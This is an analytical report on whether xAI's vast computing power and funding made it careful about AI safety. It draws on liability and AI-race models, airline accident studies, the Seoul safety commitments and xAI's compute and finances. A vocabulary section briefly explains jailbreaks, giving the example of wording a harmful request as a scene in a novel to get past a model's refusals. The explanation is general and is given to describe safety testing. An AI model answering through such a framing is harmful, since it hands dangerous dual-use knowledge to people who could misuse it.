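# xAI's resources and its safety practice: does wealth make an AI developer careful?

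## What xAI is, and the claim it puts to the test

xAI is an American artificial intelligence company that Elon Musk, who also runs the carmaker Tesla and the rocket company SpaceX, founded in 2023. It makes Grok, a chatbot and the family of AI models behind it, and it owns the social network X, once Twitter. SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026. By then xAI had some of the largest computing clusters in the world. It had also drawn criticism, from the press and from researchers at rival companies, for releasing models with little public evidence that they were safe.

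Those two facts are surprising together if one expects wealth to make a developer careful. Testing a model for dangerous abilities takes staff time and computing power, and xAI could pay for both. Its record therefore bears on the general question of whether a developer's resources predict its caution, and the answer depends a good deal on how strongly one states the claim.

### The company and its owners

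Jared Birchall, who runs Elon Musk's family office, incorporated xAI in Nevada in March 2023, according to TechSpot's *Elon Musk launches xAI, a new AI venture* (2023). In April, Musk told the broadcaster Tucker Carlson that he would start "something which I call TruthGPT", a "maximum truth-seeking AI". He was reportedly also buying thousands of graphics processors, the chips developers use to train AI models. xAI launched publicly on 12 July with the stated mission to "understand the true nature of the universe". Musk had also hinted for months that he wanted an alternative to ChatGPT, the chatbot made by xAI's rival OpenAI, according to Metz and McBride's *Elon Musk unveils A.I. startup with execs from DeepMind and Microsoft* (2023).

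*Elon Musk once said ‘with artificial intelligence, we are summoning the demon.’* (Pastis, 2023), published at xAI's launch, recounts that Musk sat on the original board of his rival OpenAI and left in 2018. In May 2023 he called himself "a huge idiot" for leaving before the company took off. In the same interview he complained that Larry Page of Google was "cavalier" about AI. Rivalry and worry were both there from the start, and it is hard to say in what proportion. xAI's first website named Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, as an adviser. Pastis noted that the site otherwise did little more than list people and a goal.

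The first model, Grok-1, followed in November 2023. Grok is a large language model, a program that learns from vast amounts of text to produce its own, and later versions also generate images and video. According to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 1 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing, xAI had released four major versions by June 2026. X gives Grok current material and an audience, which most developers have to find elsewhere. Grok can draw on roughly 350 million X posts a day. SpaceX estimates that Grok and X together had about 550 million monthly users in March 2026. About 117 million of them used Grok's AI features, up from 89 million three months earlier, so most of the reach is still X's. Because the two are connected, a bad answer from Grok can appear in a public feed within seconds, and what people post there can end up in Grok's next answer.

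On 28 March 2025, xAI bought X in an all-stock deal that valued xAI at $80 billion and X at $33 billion (Ortutay, 2025, *Elon Musk sells X to his own xAI for $33 billion*). On 2 February 2026, SpaceX bought xAI in a deal that valued the combined company at $1.25 trillion (Gerut, 2026, *Elon Musk’s SpaceX buys xAI in stunning deal valued at $1.25 trillion*). Musk said the reason for the second deal was to put data centres in space, arguing that electricity supplies on Earth could not keep up with AI. He controlled the companies on both sides of each deal, so he remained in charge.

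SpaceX listed its shares in June 2026. On 6 July, xAI took the name SpaceXAI, according to Engadget's *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI* (2026). On 4 October, Musk announced that the unit would become SpaceXSI, following President Trump's push to replace the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", according to Reuters' *Musk says he will rename SpaceXAI to SpaceXSI* (2026). This report uses "xAI" for both the company and the SpaceX division because most of the record on its safety practice is under that name.

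### Musk's warnings

Few people have warned about AI for as long or as publicly as xAI's founder, Elon Musk. In August 2014 he suggested on Twitter that it was "potentially more dangerous than nukes", as Entrepreneur's *Elon Musk* reported that autumn. In October, answering an audience question at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, he guessed that AI was probably "our biggest existential threat", meaning a threat to humanity's survival (Live Science, *Elon Musk*, 2014). In 2017 he told a meeting of American state governors that AI was a fundamental risk to civilisation, and asked for regulation. He later called for a pause in AI development, and then launched xAI.

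The contrast became a news story in July 2025, when xAI released Grok 4 without the safety report that other leading developers usually publish. Nolan (2025), in *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*, set the release against Musk's warnings and quoted Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival developer Anthropic, who called the lack of reporting "reckless". Hendrycks replied that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities, but gave no results. Nolan also pointed out that Google and OpenAI had released models before their reports were ready, though xAI had fallen further short.

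Musk had described the danger of AI in public for nine years before he started xAI, so it is difficult to explain any carelessness at the company by saying that nobody at the top believed in the danger. Still, a warning is easy to give, and while Musk's warnings are evidence of what he believed, they don't show what his company did about the danger.

### The working vocabulary

A *frontier model* is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest capability available at its release. Many safety promises cover only frontier models. xAI can hardly claim an exemption by arguing that Grok isn't one, because SpaceX names Grok as an example when it explains the term in its prospectus.

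Testers often look for a *dual-use capability* in such a model, meaning knowledge or skill that serves both legitimate work and serious harm. An explanation of how a virus evades the immune system helps a vaccine team, and it might also help somebody planning an attack. Deleting the knowledge would make the model worse at biology, so developers usually train the model to refuse certain requests and add filters around it. A *jailbreak* is a request worded to get past the refusals, for instance by presenting the question as a scene in a novel. A model can refuse every plain request in a test and still answer a jailbreak, so careful testers try both.

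Developers also steer a model with a *system prompt*, the standing instructions it receives before any user's message. These might set its tone or tell it which sources to trust. Changing a system prompt requires editing text but no retraining, so a developer can alter the behaviour of a chatbot with millions of users in an afternoon. This makes it easy to fix problems and also to introduce new ones.

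A *safety framework* is a developer's published policy on which risks it tests for and what results would stop or restrict a release. A *threshold* is one such result, stated in advance. For example, a developer might promise to hold back any model that answers more than 2% of a fixed set of questions about weapons. Without thresholds, nobody outside the company can tell whether it has kept to its framework. A developer publishes a *model card*, or system card, alongside a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards, so readers can compare them with the framework. On its *Trust & Safety* page, xAI promises detailed model cards for each of its frontier models and safety evaluations from the earliest training through to deployment.

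### What xAI signed in Seoul

xAI's most specific early promise dates from 21 May 2024, the opening day of an international AI summit in Seoul. The British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments. The list in the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* (2024) puts xAI beside Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Anthropic, and beside much smaller developers such as Cohere and Mistral AI. It was the first such pledge for xAI, which had not joined the promises that several American developers made at the White House in July 2023, the month of its launch.

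The central undertaking had a deadline. Each company would publish a safety framework "focused on severe risks" by the next summit, in France in February 2025. (xAI had only a draft by then, and was late with the finished version.) The full wording, in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), an entry in a public archive of AI policy documents, is quite specific about what a framework should contain. The signatories undertook to:

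- assess the risks of a model before deployment and, as appropriate, before and during training;
- set thresholds for intolerable risk, explain how they chose them, and give examples of situations that would cross them;
- describe the safeguards that would keep risk below the thresholds, including security for unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model;
- state what they would do if a model reached a threshold and, in the extreme case, not develop or deploy the model at all;
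- report publicly on how they carried all this out, and explain what part outsiders play in checking it.

They also agreed to give the work "sufficient resources". The drafters treated resources as something a company must assign to safety, rather than assuming that a company with plenty would do so unprompted.

The text gives companies a fair amount of latitude. The commitments are voluntary and do not name an enforcement body. Companies may change their approach if they explain why, and may withhold details whose release would increase risk or reveal commercially sensitive information. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, welcomed the commitments on the day but said that regulation would have to accompany them. Hendrycks, speaking as xAI's safety adviser, called them basic standards and a foundation for domestic law.

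The commitments are useful for comparing developers, though, because companies of very different sizes made the same promise on the same day with the same deadline. If wealth makes developers careful, the richer signatories should have kept the promise better.

### Two versions of the claim

The strong version of the claim is that enough computing power, money and staff will make any AI developer careful, whoever owns it and whatever the law requires. One clear counterexample would refute it. xAI is a counterexample only if it had frontier-scale resources at the time of the conduct in question and was less careful than it had promised to be or than comparable developers ordinarily are. A scandal alone is not enough evidence, because careful companies have accidents too. A developer's testing beforehand and its response afterwards are more informative.

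A defender of the strong version could argue that xAI is still young, that it built its clusters faster than any safety team could grow, and that resources bring caution only after a lag. This amendment seems reasonable if its defender specifies how long the lag may last, since otherwise no record could count against it. If the amendment is right, xAI's testing and disclosure should improve as the company ages. Such improvement would be evidence for the claim, unless a new law or customer concerns explain it better.

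Resources have to mean what a developer *could* spend on caution, regardless of what it does spend. Defending the claim by counting safety staff as resources would make it true by definition, because a company with few safety staff would then never count as well resourced.

The weak version says only that richer developers tend to be more careful. xAI cannot refute this by itself, any more than one short basketball player refutes the rule that basketball players are tall. Testing it means ranking several developers by resources, ranking them again by caution, and seeing how well the rankings agree. A standard measure is Spearman's rank correlation,

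ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)),

where n is the number of developers and d is the gap between a developer's two ranks. A value of 1 means that the rankings match, and −1 that one is the other upside down. Imagine seven developers whose rankings match perfectly, except that the richest is the least careful. That company is six places out and each of the others is one place out, so Σd² is 36 + 6 = 42, and ρ falls from 1 to 0.25. With so few frontier developers, a single company can do that much damage to the pattern. Equally, a fairly strong pattern might be luck: with seven developers, ρ has to reach about 0.79 before a conventional significance test rules chance out.

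The weak version would gain support if poorer developers mostly received the lowest outside safety ratings, or if xAI grew more careful as it grew richer. It would lose support if small developers matched or beat large ones, or if the ratings followed something other than wealth, such as who owns the company or which country's laws apply to it. Even a strong correlation would not show that wealth was the cause, because large developers also attract more attention from regulators and the press.

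Testing the claim requires measuring both resources and safety practice. Resources here means computing capacity, money and staff. Computing capacity is probably the clearest measure, since outsiders can estimate it from chips and power supply. Money is harder to measure in xAI's case. SpaceX reports a single AI segment that includes X as well as Grok and the data centres, so the segment's revenue includes that of a social network. xAI has also had a much larger parent company to draw on since February 2026.

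Caution means what a developer does to find and reduce risk, before and after release. The evidence for it comes from commitments, tests, disclosure and conduct, and a developer can do well on one of these and badly on another. If Hendrycks was right about Grok 4, xAI tested the model but disclosed nothing, which would be a different failure from never testing it. A company could also publish an impressive framework and then ignore it. Where the evidence conflicts, conduct and independent tests deserve more weight than a developer's documents, because the developer writes those itself.

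## Why wealth might make a developer careful, and why it might not

The most familiar reason to expect a rich company to be careful is that it has more to lose, since a court can take only what a company has. Economists worked out this argument in the 1980s, with nuclear power stations and oil spills in mind, precisely enough to show where it stops working.

### Something to lose

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) studied injurers who cannot pay in full for the harm they cause. One of his examples is an electric utility with $100 million in assets that is deciding whether to build a nuclear plant. An accident could cost the public billions, but the utility can lose no more than its $100 million. It may therefore build a plant it should not, and spend too little on making it safe.

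In a simplified form of Shavell's model, a firm chooses its spending on care, x, to make this sum as small as possible:

x + p(x)·min(A, H)

The first term is the cost of care. The second is the amount the firm expects to pay in damages, which equals the probability of an accident, p(x), times the smaller of the firm's assets, A, and the harm, H.

In an invented example, with amounts in billions of dollars, an accident does 1,000 of harm and has probability p(x) = 0.1/(1 + x), where x is the firm's spending on care. A firm that spends nothing has a 10% chance of an accident, and each further billion reduces that chance by less than the one before. The firm should stop spending when the last dollar saves it one dollar in expected damages. If its assets, A, are between 10 and 1,000, it should spend x = √(0.1·A) − 1.

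| Assets | Best spending on care | Chance of an accident | Expected harm to the public |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0 | 10% | 100 |
| 100 | about 2.2 | 3.2% | 32 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 1% | 10 |

The poorest firm faces a 10% chance of losing 10 billion, an expected loss of 1 billion. Spending 1 billion on care would reduce that expected loss by only half a billion, so the firm spends nothing. The richest firm spends 9 billion, the same amount someone would choose if they counted the harm to everyone. Wealth beyond 1,000 billion doesn't change how much a firm spends on care, because it can already pay for all the harm.

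These figures are for strict liability, under which a firm pays for any accident it causes. Under a negligence rule, it pays only if it took less care than the law requires, so a firm needs much less wealth to have a reason to take full care. A firm with assets of 250 could spend 4 on care and expect to pay 5 in damages, or spend the full 9 on care and owe nothing. Its expected total is 9 either way, so any richer firm takes full care. This result depends on courts being able to determine what full care would have been.

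However, care effectively costs a little less for a firm that an accident would bankrupt, because victims can't collect money the firm has already spent on care. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, notes that this matters little when accidents are unlikely, and in the example it raises the middle firm's care only from 2.16 to 2.18. Trout, who works for a company that insures AI risks, also reports strong evidence from environmental law that firms with too few assets to pay for their damage take less care, so the basic effect seems to be real at least for oil wells and toxic waste.

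### What a court can reach

The model assumes that a firm will have to pay for harm it causes. Suppose the chance of having to pay is only one in ten. A firm with assets of 1,000 then expects to lose as much as a firm with 100 that is certain to pay, and it spends 2.2 on care instead of 9. Dari-Mattiacci and Mangan, in *Upgrading the Theory of Tort Law Failures*, distinguish this "disappearing defendant" from a bankrupt one. The distinction matters here because more money solves only the problem of bankruptcy.

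*Keep the Future Human* (2023) argues that fault for harm from AI is hard to assign when nobody fully understands how a system works and many parties had a hand in it, and that the eventual fines may be too small for AI companies to notice. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (2026), a legal paper, describes the defences available to a developer accused of negligence. The developer could say that it could not have foreseen what its system did, that it followed accepted professional practice, or that a user's jailbreak broke the chain of causation. The paper would allow the jailbreak defence only when the jailbreak was sophisticated.

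A company can also structure itself so that a court can reach less of its wealth. When SpaceX bought xAI in February 2026, it kept xAI as a wholly owned subsidiary. According to Reuters' *The sale of xAI comes with tax, financial and legal benefits* (2026), this kept xAI's debts and legal liabilities separate from SpaceX's, while European authorities were investigating X over sexualised images from Grok. The deal valued SpaceX at $1 trillion and xAI at $250 billion. For harm that xAI had caused, the A in the formula was therefore closer to $250 billion, although xAI could now spend SpaceX's money.

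Xinhua's *Musk says xAI to no longer operate as separate company* (2026) reported in May that Musk would dissolve xAI as a separate company, so a claim over later harm can presumably reach more of SpaceX's assets. The D&O Diary's *The SpaceX xAI Merger* (2026) had already argued that the purchase made SpaceX responsible for overseeing xAI's lawsuits and regulatory troubles. If liability makes a developer careful, xAI should have become more cautious in 2026 as the separation ended.

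Some harms would cost more than any company is worth. If H in the example rises to 10,000, the right amount of care rises to about 31, which would reduce the chance of disaster to 0.3%. The trillion-dollar firm still spends 9, which leaves the chance at 1%. No court would sit after a catastrophe that ended civilisation. Musk's warnings concern this kind of harm, which the threat of a lawsuit does least to prevent. Trout points out that governments can weaken the threat further, because they find it hard to promise not to rescue an important industry after a disaster.

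The model also assumes that owners weigh small chances of large losses sensibly, but the research Trout reviews suggests they often don't. People tend either to exaggerate very small probabilities or to treat them as zero, and managers do the same. Older firms do better at this in industries that have already had a catastrophe. Frontier AI is a young industry, and Trout considers overconfidence among its founders a particular problem.

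### Money to spare

A company may also be careless because it is short of money. Maintenance, training and testing all cost money now, and a manager struggling to pay the bills can put them off. If so, wealth should make a company more careful even where nobody is likely to sue. The best evidence comes from airlines, because there have been many of them, they publish accounts, and a crash is difficult to hide.

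Rose (1990), in *Profitability and Product Quality*, studied 35 large American passenger airlines from 1957 to 1986. She compared each airline's accidents with its operating margin in the previous year, which is roughly the share of revenue left after running costs. She used the previous year's margin because an accident can itself reduce profits. She also controlled for flight length, the airline's experience, foreign routes, Alaskan conditions and the general improvement in safety over time. An operating margin one standard deviation (7.6 percentage points) higher was associated with 7.4% fewer accidents. At the average accident rate for 1981 to 1986, that meant 3.17 accidents per million departures instead of 3.42.

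Good management might explain both higher profits and fewer crashes, so Rose compared each airline with itself over time. The link between low profits and accidents became stronger, and airlines tended to have more accidents after their own less profitable years. This pattern is difficult to explain by management quality unless that rose and fell with profits too.

The effect came mainly from the smaller airlines in her sample. Among the largest, profit made no clear difference to accidents. Rose suggests that they may have found it easier to raise money, or that federal inspectors may have given them less freedom to economise. Accidents are so rare that she could not rule out an equal effect at every size. The difference was clearer in reports of "incidents", hazardous events short of an accident. Each extra percentage point of margin went with 4 to 8% fewer reported incidents at small airlines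 and about 1% more at large ones. Reporting habits may explain some of this, since a safety-conscious airline may report more of its own mistakes.

A later study by a researcher named Madsen covered 133 American airlines from 1990 to 2007. BYU News' *BYU study finds unexplored link between airlines profitability and their accident rates* reports that airlines were safest when their finances were either much better or much worse than in the recent past. Every 10% departure from a profit target, in either direction, went with a 7% lower chance of an accident. Accidents were most likely close to the target, where a small saving could decide whether an airline met it. These findings don't fit well with the idea that more money steadily makes companies safer, and they suggest that a rich company with an ambitious goal just within reach could be under as much pressure as a poor one.

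Rose measured profit, but xAI's wealth has been mostly capital, so this research should be applied to xAI with care. Bloomberg Law's *Musk's SpaceX Merger Provides Lifeline for Debt-Ridden xAI* (2026) described a company with billions of dollars of debt and scant revenue, much of it from Musk's other businesses. Trout reports a model by the economists Mary Evans and Scott Gilpatric in which a firm that mainly fears ruin from lawsuits may take *more* care than it strictly should, to protect its future profits, while a firm that mainly fears running out of money takes even less care than its assets alone would predict. A developer that owns an enormous computing cluster can still mainly fear running out of money.

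Wealthy firms also have a reason to be careful if they have a famous brand to protect. But customers mostly punish products that hurt them personally. Someone who gets bad medical advice from a chatbot can cancel a subscription, but a stranger whose photograph another user has altered may never have been a customer. Trout finds that market pressure substitutes for much of liability when a product harms customers, but for little of it when the product harms strangers. Trout also finds that reputation disciplines firms less as competition increases. The worst things a frontier model might do, such as helping somebody build a weapon, would mostly hurt people who aren't the developer's customers.

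### Ahead or behind

AI developers watch one another constantly, but the discussion so far has treated each company as if it decided how careful to be without looking at its rivals. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to create the first very powerful AI. In the model, a team's position in the race matters more than its wealth.

Each team has a capability, c, drawn at random between zero and some maximum. It then chooses a safety level, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

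A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e stands for "enmity". At e = 0 the team doesn't mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose that everybody knows everybody's capability and that the leader is ahead of the second team by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake only by going below s − Δ, so winning is worth at most s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth s(1 − e), the chance that the leader succeeds times the value of a rival's success. The second team therefore stays behind as long as

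s(1 − e) ≥ s − Δ, or s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader can maintain a safety level of at most Δ/e, where Δ is its lead and e is the enmity between teams. If its lead is at least as large as e, it can be completely safe. With e = 1 and a lead of 0.3, safety is 0.3 and the chance of disaster is 70%. Halving the enmity doubles the safety level to 0.6. Adding teams raises the risk because the leader's lead is usually smaller when there are more competitors. With full enmity and capabilities between 0 and 1, the average chance of disaster is 67% for two teams and 83% for five.

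In the model, money affects safety by raising a developer's capability. Suppose the leader has a capability of 2, its rival has 1.2, and enmity is 1. The lead is 0.8, and so is the leader's safety level. If the rival then raises a fortune, builds a larger cluster and reaches 1.8, the leader's capability is unchanged, but its lead and safety level fall to 0.2. The chance of disaster rises from 20% to 80%. If the rival kept spending until it reached 2.8, it would become the leader, with a safety level of 0.8. Money therefore makes the outcome safer when the leader has it, but more dangerous when it helps a latecomer draw level.

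If each team instead knows only its own capability, it sets its safety level in proportion to that capability, so weaker teams take larger risks. Among five teams with full enmity, a team with a capability of 1 chooses a safety level of 0.2, and a team with a capability of 4 chooses 0.8. Here too, a late entrant has reason to be careless until it catches up and more careful afterwards.

In this very simple model, teams choose once, only one wins, and every precaution slows a team down. Real developers release AI models every few months, and some safety work makes a product easier to sell. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) points out that a disaster in the model leaves every firm with nothing, an assumption that fits a global catastrophe much better than an offensive chatbot.

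In more recent models, firms make choices over time and racing is no longer inevitable. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), two firms continually choose how fast to develop, and they risk disaster only when capability exceeds what safety research can handle. Under some conditions, both racing and a slower "pacing" are stable, so the firms might settle into either. Faster safety progress, a greater hazard and more patience all favour pacing. A rich company can wait longer, so wealth could make a developer more careful if its owner is willing to wait.

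*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) models three competing laboratories. In the model, a shared rule reduces an assumed 75% chance of catastrophe from racing to 5.8%, and an assumed 25% chance to 3.8%. The starting figures are guesses, and surveys of AI researchers give much lower ones. But the laboratories in the model are the same with and without the rule, so the improvement comes from changing the terms of the competition.

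Money is also a poor substitute for time. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) observes that if development goes twice as fast, researchers have half as long to use each generation of AI for safety work before the next one replaces it. A latecomer that buys chips and hires people away from its rivals has still had less time than they have to learn how its models fail.

### One person in control

All these models treat a company as a single decision-maker. That is a simplification for most large companies, because boards, investors and managers want different things, but it is nearly accurate for xAI. The company's caution may therefore depend on what Musk wants, and its resources may make little difference.

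*‘Tap dancing through a minefield’* (Occhino, 2026) reports that Musk owns about 45% of SpaceX and controls roughly 82% of the votes. Only holders of a special class of shares can remove him as chief executive, chairman or director. According to SpaceX's *S-1/A*, his shares of that class let him elect a majority of the board, and his overall voting majority lets him elect the rest. Shareholders must take their claims to arbitration, and they need at least 3% of the stock, worth tens of billions of dollars, to sue on the company's behalf. Before the listing, three large public pension investors warned that this would be the most management-friendly structure any company of its size had brought to the American market. These rules came too late to explain what xAI did in 2023 or 2025, but Musk controlled xAI then too.

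This kind of control could make a developer unusually careful. A founder who fears AI can delay a release without asking anyone and ignore investors who want faster growth. Most of Musk's fortune, which has hovered around a trillion dollars, is in shares he could not sell quickly, so he would lose more than anyone else from a ruinous accident. But if he misjudges a risk, or cares more about beating a rival, nobody at the company can overrule him. Founder control probably makes both very careful and very careless companies more likely, without favouring either. It also makes the e in the race model close to a measure of one man's feelings about his competitors, which in Musk's case include OpenAI, a company he regretted leaving.

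### What each account predicts for xAI

For a company that entered late, became rich quickly and answers to one person, the accounts lead to different expectations.

| What drives caution | What xAI should do | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fear of liability | Guard best against harms that victims can trace and sue over, and least against catastrophe | Serious work on catastrophic risk alongside neglect of everyday harms |
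| Money to spare | Economise on safety while it loses money, and improve as its finances ease | No improvement after large new funds arrive |
| Position in the race | Take risks while it is behind, and become more careful once it has a lead | Great care while behind, or carelessness with a clear lead |
| The founder's priorities | Follow Musk's attention, whatever its finances or rank | Changes that follow a new law or a customer's demand and owe nothing to his views |

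The last two are the hardest to tell apart, since a latecomer with a competitive founder has both reasons to hurry. It helps to consider how long the skipped precaution would have taken. Months of testing before a release could lose a developer the race, so one that skips them may only be responding to its rivals. Publishing the results of tests it has already run takes perhaps a few days. If xAI had tested Grok 4 for dangerous capabilities, as its adviser Dan Hendrycks said, neither a lack of money nor the race explains very well why it released the model without a report. Either the results were embarrassing, or the people in charge did not think a report was worth the trouble.

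## Computing power, money and the rise of Grok

When xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025, it had some of the largest AI computing facilities in the world and was losing billions of dollars a year. A year later it had several times as much computing power and was renting some of it to competitors. Whether xAI had the resources to be careful therefore depends on the date and on whether one measures computing power or money.

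### The clusters in Memphis

xAI built its first large cluster, Colossus, in a disused appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee. According to Data Centre Magazine's *Top 10 Hyperscale Data Centre Companies*, it filled the building with 100,000 graphics processors in 122 days. The chips were H100s, which Nvidia makes for AI work. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the computing behind AI, assumes that an H100 draws up to 700 watts and that the equipment around it slightly more than doubles that. On those figures, 100,000 chips need about 140 megawatts before cooling. Epoch believes that mobile gas turbines supplied most of the electricity while xAI was training Grok 4.

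Epoch AI finds that xAI's Colossus was the world's largest AI data centre from September 2024 to June 2025. Data centres use different chips, so Epoch measures each one by the number of H100s that could do the same work. Colossus doubled to the equivalent of 200,000 H100s in February 2025. In June, a site in New Carlisle, Indiana, which Amazon owns and Anthropic uses, overtook it. xAI released Grok 4 about two weeks later, so a lack of computing power can't explain the missing safety report.

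By then xAI was already building Colossus 2, also in Memphis, with gas turbines just across the state line in Mississippi. Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* suggests that xAI may have put the turbines there to get permission to run them sooner. Epoch followed the construction in satellite images, estimated the site's power from its cooling equipment, and compared the results with the chip numbers in SpaceX's stock market filing.

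| Date | Chips installed | H100-equivalents | Power for computing | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 110,000 | 278,000 | 239 MW | $9.1 billion |
| April 2026 | 220,000 | 556,000 | 490 MW | $18.6 billion |
| June 2026 | at least 440,000 | 1,112,000 | 946 MW | $35.8 billion |
| Early 2027 (projected) | not stated | 1,824,000 | 1,531 MW | $58.0 billion |

In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) called Colossus 2 the largest AI data centre in the world in November 2026. They estimated that it had about 14 times the computing capacity of Huawei's site at Horinger, one of the largest in China. Colossus 2's lead over other American sites was much smaller. Epoch had projected that Meta's Prometheus and OpenAI's site in Abilene, Texas, would each reach about a million H100-equivalents by the start of November.

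Colossus 2 may not be the largest data center by electrical power. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) ranked it second, with 946 megawatts to New Carlisle's 1,037, while another Epoch AI page ranked it first, with 1,246 megawatts. Epoch says its power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time, so both figures could be reasonable. Because newer chips do more work per watt, a site can be second in power and first in computing.

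### One large site, a smaller total

The developer with the largest data centre may not have the most computing power, because its rivals may use many sites. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates how much computing power each of five leading developers was using in December 2025, wherever the chips were and whoever owned them.

| Developer | H100-equivalents in use | 90% range |
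|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| xAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

xAI was probably last of the five, with about a third of OpenAI's total. Forecasters had expected it to do better. The Decoder's *Semianalysis says Colossus 2 puts xAI ahead of Meta and Anthropic* reported a projection that the new site would carry xAI past both companies by the third quarter of 2025, though not past OpenAI. By Epoch's account, the first chips at Colossus 2 came online only in October.

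Among these five developers, xAI ranks first in wealth if the measure is the largest single site, but fifth if it is total computing power in use. Its total is still enormous, and many of the smaller companies that signed the Seoul commitments had nothing comparable. The strong version of the claim, that enough resources will make any developer careful, therefore applies to xAI, with its 615,000 H100-equivalents, unless the claim's defenders define "enough" as a very high amount. The weak version compares developers, and it would be a mistake to treat xAI as the richest in that comparison.

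### From chips to a training run

The size of a training run is the number of arithmetic operations it takes:

operations = chips × operations per chip per second × utilisation × seconds

Utilisation is the share of a chip's top speed that it actually achieves. It is well below 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for one another. An H100 can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at the precision developers have commonly used for training. With 100,000 chips at 35% utilisation for 90 days, or about 7.8 million seconds, the total is

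100,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.35 × 7.8 × 10⁶ ≈ 2.7 × 10²⁶ operations.

Grok 3, which xAI released in February 2025, was the first model that Epoch AI estimated had taken more than 10²⁶ operations to train. Epoch AI's estimate for Grok 4 is about 5 × 10²⁶, the largest training run it knew of. At 35% utilisation, the Grok 4 run would have taken about 165 days on xAI's original 100,000 chips, or about 83 days on the cluster after it doubled in size.

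Epoch also estimates that Grok 4 took 246 million H100-hours, which would take 200,000 chips only 51 days. The two estimates agree if the chips averaged 56% of their top speed, which is high for a cluster of that size. xAI may have used less precise arithmetic, which is faster, or one of the estimates may be wrong. Epoch warns that both depend largely on xAI's public statements, which are often vague.

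xAI trained Grok 4 using pre-training, in which a model learns to predict text, and reinforcement learning, in which it attempts problems and training rewards the attempts that succeed. TBPN Digest's *Grok 4 launches at the AI frontier* (2025) reports that xAI used equal computing power for each, and describes this as a first in the industry. If "equal" means equal time on the chips, reinforcement learning probably used fewer operations, because a model has to write out its attempts piece by piece, which uses the chips less efficiently.

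Epoch estimates that the Grok 4 training run cost $490 million, including 310 gigawatt-hours of electricity. Safety testing would have added very little to that. Ten testers earning $1 million a year each would cost about $830,000 for a month, or less than 0.2% of the total. Computing power for the tests would add to the bill, and good testers may be hard to find, but even ten times that amount would be less than 2% of the cost of the run.

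If all of Colossus 2 ran for 90 days at 35% utilisation, it could perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, six times the estimate for Grok 4. This is an upper limit for xAI because it shares the site with Anthropic and Cursor, a company that makes a programming tool.

### Who paid for it

Investors paid for the early growth. xAI announced funding rounds of $6 billion each in May and December 2024, about $10 billion in mid-2025, half of it debt, and $20 billion in January 2026. SpaceX bought the company a month later.

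SpaceX's filings then made the costs much clearer to outsiders. Morningstar's *SpaceX’s IPO filing* reports that the AI segment, including X, lost $6.4 billion in 2025 and another $2.5 billion in the first quarter of 2026. That quarter, AI accounted for $7.7 billion of SpaceX's $10.1 billion in capital spending, SpaceX's cash fell from $24.8 billion to $15.9 billion, and its debt reached $29.1 billion.

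SpaceX listed its shares on 12 June, and its first results as a public company covered the second quarter. AI revenue rose to $2.56 billion, from $737 million a year earlier, according to Engadget's *SpaceX's first public earnings statement shows the financials of an AI company* (2026). SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that the AI segment still made an operating loss of $1.26 billion. ICTbusiness put the quarter's capital spending on AI at $15.8 billion. The operating loss excludes most of that spending because accountants spread the cost of equipment over the years it is in use.

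In the third quarter, however, AI revenue nearly tripled to $7.56 billion and passed that of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet business, according to Gerut (2026), in *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company*. SpaceX made an operating profit of $2.79 billion. Its connectivity business, which is mostly Starlink, earned $2.37 billion of that, so rockets and AI together must have made roughly $0.4 billion. The AI business was probably near breaking even. SpaceX still spent $19.6 billion on capital investment in the quarter.

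These dates help test whether companies neglect safety when they are short of money. xAI was raising money and losing it throughout 2025, so a shortage of cash might explain some cost-cutting that year. It gained access to SpaceX's money in February 2026, and its own business improved sharply in the third quarter. If money was the obstacle, its safety work should have improved after one of those dates. But even in 2025 xAI could spend about half a billion dollars on one training run, so its spending reflected its priorities as well as its shortage of cash.

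### Grok's place among its rivals

xAI's first model was not at the frontier. In the company's own tests in November 2023, Grok-1 did better than GPT-3.5, the model behind the free version of ChatGPT, and clearly worse than GPT-4. Grok-2, in August 2024, was much closer. It tied for second place on the public leaderboard now called LMArena, where visitors compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. Grok 3 took first place there in February 2025.

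xAI made larger claims for Grok 4. At the launch in July 2025, it reported 44.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very difficult questions from academic experts, against 26.9% for the next-best model. The figure was for Grok 4 Heavy, a version that runs several copies of the model in parallel. xAI also reported a perfect score on AIME 2025, an American school mathematics competition. TBPN Digest treats that as a sign that the questions had got into the training data. They had been public for months, so this is possible, though a strong enough model could also simply have solved them.

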